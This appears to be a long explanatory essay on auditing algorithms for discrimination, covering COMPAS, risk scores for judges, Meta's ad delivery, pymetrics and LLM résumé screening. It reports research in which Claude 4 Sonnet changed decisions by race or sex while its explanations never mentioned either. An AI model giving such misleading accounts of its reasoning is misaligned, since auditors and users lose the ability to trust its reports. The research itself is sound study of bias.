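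Meta, which owns Facebook, introduced a correction for housing advertisements in 2023 and later extended it to jobs and credit. It compares a group's share of one advertisement's views with its share of all the advertisements recently shown to the same audience, and tries to bring the two closer. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the correction from outside. Without it, the racial difference exceeded 10% in all 18 housing cases, while the gender difference was under 5% in 15 of them. The correction generally narrowed the differences, but it also raised the price of each advertisement, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

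An audit of only the employer's settings in the lumber experiment would have found a neutral target audience. The skew came from the employer's picture, Facebook's predictions and users' past behaviour. In the budget experiment, it also came from the bids of unrelated companies. Whether a platform is legally liable for its share of the skew is a separate question.

### What judges do with risk scores

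After the software produces an output, a person often decides what to do with it. The best evidence on this comes from American judges, because many of them see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again.

Judges in Kentucky could already see defendants' risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, which carried no recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%, although the scores were calculated as before. In a revised version, Albright (2025) allowed for judges who had ignored the scores before the reform and attributed a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation. Albright suggests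 that the recommendation gave judges cover, because the legislature would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores. Albright found that this was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. This result deserves a little caution because the introduction to the revised version does not mention it, but the mechanism is easy to demonstrate.

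Suppose a tool recommends release for 60% of 1,000 white defendants and 60% of 1,000 Black defendants, so the ratio between the two rates is 1. Of the white defendants, 800 appear in the north of the state and 200 in the south, and for Black defendants the numbers are reversed. The tool recommends release at the same rate in both regions. Northern judges accept 90% of the recommendations to release and southern judges accept 50%, whatever the defendant's race, and they detain everyone else.

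white defendants released: (480 × 0.9) + (120 × 0.5) = 492
Black defendants released: (120 × 0.9) + (480 × 0.5) = 348

The ratio is 348 ÷ 492 = 0.71. Neither the tool nor any judge treated two similar defendants differently because of race. An auditor could certify the tool and each courtroom separately and still miss the disparity, which appears only when results from across the state are combined.

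Judges' decisions in Kentucky varied by region. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to stay in jail before trial than those in cities and suburbs. The economist Megan Stevenson, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), found that this gap shrank and eventually reversed.

Some judges also treat similar defendants differently. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, and the scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, report that young or employed defendants tended to benefit from the departures, while Black defendants tended to receive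 longer sentences. Interviews in four large courts, described in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest that judges also cited the scores selectively, when doing so helped to justify a harsh decision.

Human discretion can also make outcomes more equal. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), staff who screened child maltreatment reports helped narrow racial disparities by changing how they responded to risk scores, because they knew the underlying data might be biased.

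Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most on judges' decisions. In the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them about 70% of the time. Yet their rates of wrongly strict and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly, across race and gender, from those of judges who had not seen the recommendations. Human use of a score sometimes creates a disparity and sometimes changes very little, and an auditor can find out which only by studying the courtroom as well as the score.

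### Many hands and assigned duties

A company accused of discrimination could use the argument above to avoid blame. In Barcelona, the platform's maker could point to the analysts' keywords, the analysts to the employers' requirements, and the employers to the shortlists they received. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She warned that when many people contribute to a harm done through a computer system, perhaps none of them will answer for it. Defining the system broadly seems to make this problem worse, because it includes more people.

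People were already working on these systems before anyone studied them. Seaver's examples show that counting those people as part of the system can also make it easier to find someone responsible. People who call an algorithm autonomous have nobody to complain to, whereas Alciné reached a manager whose colleagues could change the product overnight.

The excuse works only if a person must be the sole or main cause of a harm to be held responsible for it, and most workplaces do not operate that way. A nurse who fails to record a dose is at fault even if the patient's death also had three other causes. Where harms can have several causes, it is better to assign duties in advance and hold each party to its own. Nissenbaum similarly argued for clear standards of care for people who build software and strict liability for those who sell it.

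In Barcelona, analysts could be required to log their search terms and filters, and the agency to compare men and women at every stage. The platform's maker could be required by contract to disclose its test results. Galdón-Clavell recommends much the same. Nobody knows how many points of the gap the keywords caused, but an auditor can still check whether an analyst kept a log.

Duties like these can become mere paperwork, and they fail if the people responsible lack the information to carry them out. The EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems are due to apply from December 2027, requires providers of hiring software to monitor its performance after they sell it. As Galdón-Clavell points out, the organisations that use the software hold much of the data providers would need, such as who applied and who was shortlisted. A vendor like TalentClue would have to look for disparities in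 its customers' records, and a customer like Barcelona Activa would have to explain shortlists drawn from a ranking it cannot inspect.

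## How can the same system pass one audit and fail another?

Even if TalentClue's maker obtained its customers' records, someone would still have to decide which mistakes to count, which groups to compare, and whether to combine the results for different jobs. An auditor without such records has to invent test cases and decide how closely they should resemble real ones. Two careful auditors can make these choices differently and publish opposite conclusions about the same system, even if neither makes a calculation error.

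### ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS

The most famous dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

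| Result after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Both differences in error rates disadvantaged Black defendants.

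Northpointe examined the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It started from the rating instead. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the rating meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups.

Both sets of percentages come from the same eight numbers. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how often such labels are right, which is Northpointe's measure. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's measure, the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway.

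### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures are tied together by an identity, an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend.
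- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels higher risk.

If 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 50%, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, it labels 60% of the 500 who reoffend, or 300 people, as higher risk. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it and 200 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 40%.

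In another group of 1,000 defendants, the base rate is 30%, with the same PPV and FNR. The tool labels 180 of the 300 people who reoffend. Since the PPV is 60%, it labels 300 people in total, including 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 17%.

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but a member of the first group who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the label. In the Broward data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, any imperfect tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

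### What the identity leaves open

The identity is a good reason not to treat ProPublica's gap as proof that somebody put race into the formula, but it is a much weaker defence of COMPAS than it may seem.

It does not justify the size of the gap. If the invented tool had a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. The first would still be more than twice the second, but the difference would be 6 percentage points instead of 23. Only 61% of all the people COMPAS rated higher risk were arrested again, so better predictions could have spared many people a wrong label.

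Keeping PPVs equal is also a choice. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could have kept them equal and matched the false positive rates, but only by missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. The alternative, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases, is to let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each race. With separate thresholds, a court would openly use race to decide what a score of 5 means, which many people would consider worse than the original problem.

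The base rate, p, can also be wrong, and the identity doesn't reveal the error because it holds for any value of p. The data record arrests, and police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 25%, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

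How much the gap matters depends on what a court does with the label. If the court adds 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of 6.4 days more than white defendants who also would not have reoffended (30 × (0.449 − 0.235) = 6.4). If the court uses the label to offer help, the same gap might favour Black defendants.

### The parts of the dispute that data could settle

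Part of the dispute was factual. Northpointe complained that combining medium and high scores had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* showed that counting only high scores made the disparity worse. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be classed as higher risk, instead of about twice as likely.

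The company also said that ProPublica had ignored base rates. ProPublica replied that it had adjusted for later reoffending, criminal history, age and sex, and that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Chouldechova ran a similar check on people who did not reoffend. Before adjustment, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72.

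Those factors explain only part of the gap. The remainder depends on how the analyst adjusts for age, so it doesn't prove that COMPAS responds to race. ProPublica sorted people into three age bands, which put 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds together. If scores fall steeply between those ages and the Black defendants in that band were younger than the others, some of the apparent effect of race would be an effect of age.

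ProPublica incorrectly stated that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. A higher score was associated with a larger increase in the odds of reoffending for white defendants, but they had a lower base rate.

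*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important mistake in the two-year datasets, which a growing number of researchers had used to test definitions of fairness. Such errors affect some measures more than others. If a dataset contains too many reoffenders, for example, the base rate and the PPV will be too high, but the false positive rate will not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend.

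### A different grouping gives a different verdict

COMPAS passes by Northpointe's measure when the auditor compares Black and white defendants, but fails when the auditor compares men and women. By ProPublica's estimate, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with a high score. A judge who treated a high score as equally reliable for both would be too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

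The comparison group matters too. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and argued that COMPAS had a disparate impact on Hispanic people. In ProPublica's regression, however, Hispanic defendants were less likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records. Both results can be right, because "everyone else" includes Black defendants and the regression holds criminal history constant. A newspaper that printed only one of them would mislead its readers.

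### One total or one result per job

Auditors must also choose the unit for which they calculate a result. Suppose an employer fills two kinds of job, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

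Each job is far below the 0.8 benchmark, but the combined result shows no disparity. If job 1 is in management and job 2 is in the warehouse, the total hides the disparities an investigator should be looking for. Combining results can also reveal a problem that the separate results hide, as with the invented northern and southern judges who released people at different rates. An auditor who has the data should calculate both the separate and combined results.

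### Three studies of pymetrics

The two-job problem arose on a large scale at pymetrics, which screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of the client's current employees played, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. The company said it tested every model against the 0.8 benchmark before using it and discarded models that failed.

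Researchers at pymetrics published an analysis of real applicants in 2023. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the analysis found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. But it reported only totals across all applications.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier outside audit that pymetrics paid for. The auditors had the source code, documentation and data, far more than most outsiders get. They concluded that the software did what the company had promised and had reasonable safeguards against human error and deliberate cheating. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not change the audit's methods or results.

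The audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before it put a model into use. For those tests, the company typically used a sample of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, balanced so that each group was the same size. The people who apply for a particular job may play quite differently from that sample, so a model could pass these tests legitimately and still fail with real applicants. The company said it kept checking models after it deployed them, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit that claim. Their web page, *Algorithm Audits*, describes the main question as whether the code faithfully implemented the 0.8 rule.

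Bommasani and colleagues then obtained the records of real applicants, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings. When they combined all the positions, they also found no ratio below 0.8. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

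They then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact, the term in US employment practice for a disparity that prompts scrutiny, if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The second condition matters most when there are few applicants. If a model recommends 18 of 30 white applicants and 14 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.78, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it recommends 180 of 300 white applicants and 140 of 300 Black applicants, the ratio is the same, but chance is a poor explanation.

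| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. A test that wrongly flags one fair position in 20 would flag about 39 out of 772 even if every position were fair. The researchers used a standard method that tightens the requirement for flagging a position until, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, who might investigate one employer rather than hundreds.

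Even the corrected result can sound small or large, depending on which figure is quoted. About 11% of the positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. A vendor would probably prefer to quote the 11% figure, and a campaigner the 31% figure.

### How far to trust the pymetrics figures

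About 60% of the race data were missing. Pymetrics could ask applicants their race only if the employer allowed it, and applicants could decline to answer. The percentages in the table exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants identified themselves as members of the group concerned, so multiplying 10.6% by 1,746 would not give a valid count.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that the gaps in the data made them undercount the affected positions and people. That is reasonable for the number of people but less certain for the percentages, since applicants who state their race may differ from those who do not, and positions with many applicants may differ from those with few. The researchers also applied an American standard to a worldwide pool of applicants, of whom only 16% gave the United States as their country and 54% had no country on record.

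The study covers recommendations, not hires, and cannot show whether the games picked good workers. But it is the best evidence of the three on whether real applicants faced disparities, because it uses their actual results and analyzes each job separately, as the 1978 federal guidelines did. The official example for New York City's audit law appears to repeat the mistake of merging the data for all jobs.

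The researchers also analyzed the results by person. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. For any number of applications, more people were recommended for none than would be expected if each position had judged them independently. Neither an audit of a single employer nor a comparison of racial groups could detect this.

The earlier code audit by Wilson and colleagues had some value because it could have revealed whether pymetrics had lied about its testing, which a study of outcomes could not easily have done. The problem arises when a company or its customers treat a finding that the code runs the promised test as a finding that the tool does not disadvantage Black applicants. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing would not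 produce accountability on its own.

### Testing language models with paired résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read job applications. An auditor can give such a model thousands of résumés in an afternoon, so the old method of sending out pairs of résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names is now quick. The results depend heavily on which model the auditor tests and what else is in the prompt, the text the model receives.

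*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview for a real job posting.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

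Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers caused it by trying to correct their models. The finding that recent models lack a bias towards white names is well supported, since the thirteen tested come from eight developers. The claim about the older generation is much weaker because it rests on one model. The study did not examine how any developer trained its models, so its explanation for the reversal is a plausible guess.

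The result also depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points gives an impact ratio of about 0.98, which would pass an audit based on the 0.8 benchmark. The paired test is more sensitive because it isolates the decisions that changed with the name. In 953 pairs only the white-sounding candidate got the interview, and in 443 pairs only the Black-sounding one did.

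The choice of which groups to compare also affects the result. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku would have passed an audit that checked only race, because it showed no significant difference by race. But it favoured women over men by 5.8 points. Because it approved only about a quarter of candidates, that gap put the impact ratio for men at roughly 0.79, just below the benchmark.

### Adding realistic details to the test

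The prompts in that study contained little besides a job posting and a candidate. An employer's prompt is usually longer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the extra material matters. They began with simple tests like those in earlier research, including an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. Then they added details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

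With these additions, the models' interview rates for different groups differed by up to 12 percentage points, even though the instruction not to discriminate remained. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Small changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. Three leading models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they read a description of Meta's culture and answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also asked for only the top 10%. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description, which seemed the most obvious cause, made little difference.

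The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its explanations never mentioned either. An auditor who relied on them would have seen acceptable reasons for all 63 decisions and found no discrimination.

Taking names off the résumés would not have been enough either. Some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal things besides race, but most of the preference went away when Karvonen and Marks neutralised a pattern in the models' internal calculations that tracked race in unrelated examples. That is fairly strong evidence that the models were responding to race.

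Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues measured a racial gap of 0.37 points, which could be due to chance given the number of models they tested. Karvonen and Marks measured a gap of at least 6 points when the prompt included Meta's description. The résumés and instructions also differed, so the description may not account for the whole difference. Still, an employer who had read only the first study would view the model very differently from one who had read only the second.

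Even the more realistic scenarios differed from actual hiring. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that most of their scenarios lacked the detailed job description that any actual employer would supply, and that they covered only one part of the hiring process. Neither study tested a product that an employer had bought and set up. The 12 points are best read as a warning that a clean result may not carry over to a new prompt, not as an estimate of what happens to applicants.

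### A fair disagreement or a bad test

ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on every number in the Broward table and still disagree about COMPAS, because they dispute who should bear the harm from the tool's mistakes. More data cannot settle that. Amsterdam faced a similar choice with Smart Check and at least gave a reason for the measure it picked. Auditors should give their reason before seeing the results, then publish the other measures and the base rates so that readers can challenge the choice.

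Combining the results for all of pymetrics' positions is a mistake if the audit aims to find out whether applicants for a particular job had an equal chance. An applicant who loses a management job because of a biased model gains nothing from an opposite bias in the model for a warehouse job. Testing a language model without the text it will be given in use is a similar mistake, at least when the auditor goes on to certify the finished product.

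One way to tell the two situations apart is to plant a bias and check whether the audit detects it. Someone could rig one hiring model against group A and another against group B, as in the two-job example. An audit that then reports a ratio of 1.00 has failed, whatever the auditor believes about fairness.

Both measures in the COMPAS dispute would pass such a trial, but the false positive rate would pass more clearly. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50%, 500 were rated low risk. If someone picked 100 of those 500 at random and gave them the higher-risk label, about 60 of the 100 would be people who did not reoffend. The false positive rate would rise from 40% to 52%, while the PPV, Northpointe's measure, would fall only from 60% to 57%. An auditor who relied on the PPV alone could easily mistake that change for noise.

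## Could an auditor with full access trace a disparity to particular decisions?

Suppose the investigator at Millbrook gets everything: the past loan records, the training program, the model, the minutes of every meeting and permission to rerun any step. Suppose everyone also agrees that the 15-point gap in approvals is what needs explaining. Kleinberg and colleagues think the investigator could then divide the gap among the choices that produced it. Their argument is the best one against the view that bias in software is too scattered to trace.

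The real reasons for a human decision may be hidden even from the person who made it, because people make many choices automatically and make up explanations afterwards. In one eye-tracking study, recruiters spent about six seconds on each résumé. Statistics often can't settle the matter either. If a firm made 10 hires in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered, nobody can tell whether it passed over someone equally qualified.

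To train a model, people must choose a target, a list of inputs and a set of past cases. A company can store all three and give them to an auditor. The model follows from those choices, so in Kleinberg and colleagues' view it cannot add any bias of its own. On this view, any part of the disparity that the choices do not explain must reflect differences between the groups that existed before anyone applied.

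They also expect a new kind of smoking gun, in which a company's own files contradict its stated reason for choosing a target. Suppose Millbrook's managers say they chose missed payments because punctuality matters most to the company, but years of internal reports show that it judges branches only by how much money borrowers eventually repay. An investigator could use that contradiction as evidence without needing a confession.

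### The formula for dividing a gap

The paper's appendix expresses the argument as a formula about average scores. For any way of scoring people, D is the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's average. The formula uses five other symbols:

- f is a person's true quality, such as how productive they would be in a job.
- g is the outcome that the designer chose to measure instead.
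- r is the part of a person's full description that the designer recorded.
- h is the rule that the designer would ideally apply to those recorded details.
- t is the rule that training actually produced.

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The model's actual score, t∘r, is the trained rule applied to the recorded details. Suppose Millbrook scores applicants from 0 to 100, and white applicants average 10 points more than Black applicants.

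| What the score measures | Gap in average scores | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| True ability to repay (f) | 4 | 4, from differences already present in society |
| Missed payments (g) | 7 | 3, from the choice of target |
| Ideal rule using only the recorded inputs (h∘r) | 9 | 2, from the choice of inputs |
| The model that Millbrook uses (t∘r) | 10 | 1, from training |

The investigator could then report that Millbrook's own choices added 6 of the 10 points. If a choice narrows the gap, its step is negative.

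The two sides of the formula are always equal because each gap in the middle is added once and subtracted once. This doesn't show whether an investigator can measure the four parts. The formula also splits a gap in average scores, while the newspaper reported a gap in approvals. Approvals also depend on the threshold, and the formula has no term for it.

### When the records are missing or the system keeps changing

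Kleinberg and colleagues limit their claim to systems whose data, training program and model are "fixed, stored objects" that someone can inspect. They exclude web search and online advertising as those systems currently work, because new data arrive constantly and the training program keeps producing new models. A company running such a system may never have stored enough to reconstruct it as it was at a given moment. Their method may therefore not work for the skewed job advertisements on Facebook.

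They think the law could require companies to keep more records, and that the storage costs would be manageable, because the United States made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market after the 2008 financial crisis. Government agencies have a different problem, because they often buy their models from vendors that do not want to reveal how the models work.

Even a willing organisation may lack the records an auditor needs. Barcelona Activa had no log of its analysts' searches, and Amsterdam could not reproduce the way it had divided its data. Decisions that people make after the model produces its output are also only partly traceable. A good log would show each time a loan officer overrode the score, but the officer's reasons would be as hard to establish as a recruiter's.

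The recorded choices also may not fully determine the model, because many training programs use randomness, for example to set the order in which they read the records. If Millbrook reran its program several times and the score gap ranged from 9.2 to 11 points, training would have added between 0.2 and 2 points. Millbrook could store the random numbers and reproduce the exact model, but it would be strange to call those numbers a decision.

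Kleinberg and colleagues propose a check for tampering at this stage. An outsider runs a separate training procedure on the same target, inputs and data, and becomes suspicious if the resulting model is much more accurate than the company's. This would catch a programmer who had secretly lowered women's scores in a way that made the model less accurate, but not a company that trained many equally accurate models and deliberately chose the one with the widest gap, unless the company had saved the rejected models.

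### True ability is not in the records

The most serious difficulty is f, the true quality from which the formula starts. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the problem when they discuss human recruiters, asking whether good work even for a cashier means a balanced till, punctuality, returning customers or total sales. A company that uses software still has to answer that question, and its records contain only the outcomes it chose to measure.

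The investigator therefore has to choose a reference point. Suppose some of Millbrook's Black applicants have irregular wages because employers discriminated against them. The investigator might decide not to count the resulting difference in ability to repay as a real difference in creditworthiness, and set D(f) at 0 instead of 4. The target's share then rises from 3 points to 7, and the total for Millbrook's choices rises from 6 to 10, even though the records are the same. Millbrook's lawyers would prefer the first calculation and the applicants' lawyers the second, and the investigator cannot determine which is right by rerunning the model.

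The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues came unusually close to measuring f, because the researchers could compare predicted costs with patients' medical records. This is a large part of why they could argue so convincingly that the choice of target caused the disparity. Lenders don't have data this good, especially on people they refused.

### What if two choices cause the gap together?

An investigator can ask the narrower question of how much each choice changed the approval gap, compared with some other version of the system. Millbrook retrains its model with and without postcode, and with each of two targets.

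| Target | Gap without postcode | Gap with postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans | 2 points | 4 points |
| Missed payments | 5 points | 15 points |

The pattern is plausible because Millbrook's Black and white borrowers differed in missed payments but not in unpaid loans, so postcode matters much more when the model predicts missed payments.

The baseline gap is 2 points, so the two choices account for the other 13. If the investigator adds postcode first, the gap rises from 2 to 4, and 2 points are attributed to postcode. Changing the target then raises the gap from 4 to 15, and 11 points are attributed to the target. In the opposite order, 3 points are attributed to the target and 10 to postcode. The four retrained models are the same in both calculations.

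Kleinberg and colleagues' formula changes the target before the inputs. Here, that order would attribute 3 points to the target and 10 to postcode. The appendix does not discuss any other order.

A common solution is to average over every possible order:

postcode: (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6
target: (11 + 3) ÷ 2 = 7

These averages are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation. They add up to the 13 points, they do not depend on which choice the investigator tries first, and a choice that never affects the gap gets a value of zero. An investigator who must give one figure for each choice would struggle to find a better method.

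Reversing either choice would cut the gap by more than that choice's Shapley value. Removing postcode from the current system would cut the gap by 10 points, from 15 to 5, while its Shapley value is 6. Restoring the old target instead would cut it by 11, while the Shapley value of the target change is 7. The two reductions add up to 21, more than the whole gap, because 8 of the 15 points appear only when both choices are present and are therefore counted in both reductions. Shapley averaging splits those 8 points equally, but this is a convention for sharing and does not establish who deserves blame. If one team had set the target years earlier and a second team added postcode after seeing the likely effect, many people would hold the second team responsible for all 10 points.

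The baseline matters here too. If every other lender already predicts missed payments, Millbrook could argue that the comparison should start from the industry's usual target. The baseline gap would then be 5 points, and postcode would account for the other 10. The number of models required also doubles with each yes-or-no choice, so two choices require four models, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million.

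*Who's responsible?* (2019) applied this averaging to real data, dividing the unfairness of a model for classifying photographs of faces between the training program and the photographs. The model fell 22.9 points short of an imaginary program that was perfectly fair. The calculation assigned 22.1 of these points to the training program and 0.8 to the photographs. Much of the training program's share comes from the choice of baseline, since any real program looks bad beside one that is always fair. A comparison with another ordinary program that the skewed photographs affected just as badly would have left almost no difference to assign.

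*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a different baseline, a classifier that guesses at random, and measures how the data on men and on women each move the result away from it. Random guessing is a reasonable baseline because it favours nobody, but a perfectly fair program is a reasonable one too. A reader who saw only the final percentages from two studies with different baselines could not meaningfully compare them.

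### Which kind of access helps most?

Few auditors get nearly as much access as the Millbrook investigator has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the main levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this could show at Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see the outputs | Whether a different postcode changes a decision |
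| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it further | How the model combines postcode with other details |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, details of use | Where the gap came from, and why the team made its choices |

They also describe grey-box access, in which the auditor sees only some of the internal calculations.

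Black-box tests make the cause of a disparity hard to trace because the auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. A filter that removes applications before they reach the model looks the same as a model that rejects them. A company that knows the tests in advance can also correct its answers to those cases without changing anything else. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access when the stakes are high. They note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued instead that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code.

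An auditor tracing a disparity would probably learn more from the training data and development records than from the weights. The weights show how much postcode affects the model's output, but the auditor needs the loan records and the training program to find out what would have happened if the model had been trained to predict something else.

White-box access may not include those records. Casper and colleagues class source code as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as part of white-box access, but adds that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. An auditor could therefore truthfully claim to have had white-box access and still have been unable to run any of the four comparisons in the Millbrook example. The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and observes that stronger access brings an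 auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The Millbrook investigator has to rebuild the system, and companies resist giving stronger access because it could make this possible.

Casper and colleagues think companies can manage the risk of leaks. An auditor could run tests on the company's servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room at its offices under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

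The quality of the data matters as much as the level of access. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to measure the gap between groups, one of the simplest tasks in auditing. When the auditor worked from individual records, common privacy protections, such as removing details or anonymising the records, could still greatly increase the errors.

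Suppose Millbrook releases a random 4% of its 1,400 applications. The auditor gets records for 40 white applicants and 16 Black ones, so an estimate of the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 29 points, and the auditor could not tell which group did worse. A company could supply such data, take credit for cooperating and reveal very little, a risk that Zaccour and colleagues also raise. Accurate summary statistics would avoid this problem, but nobody can retrain a model on them.

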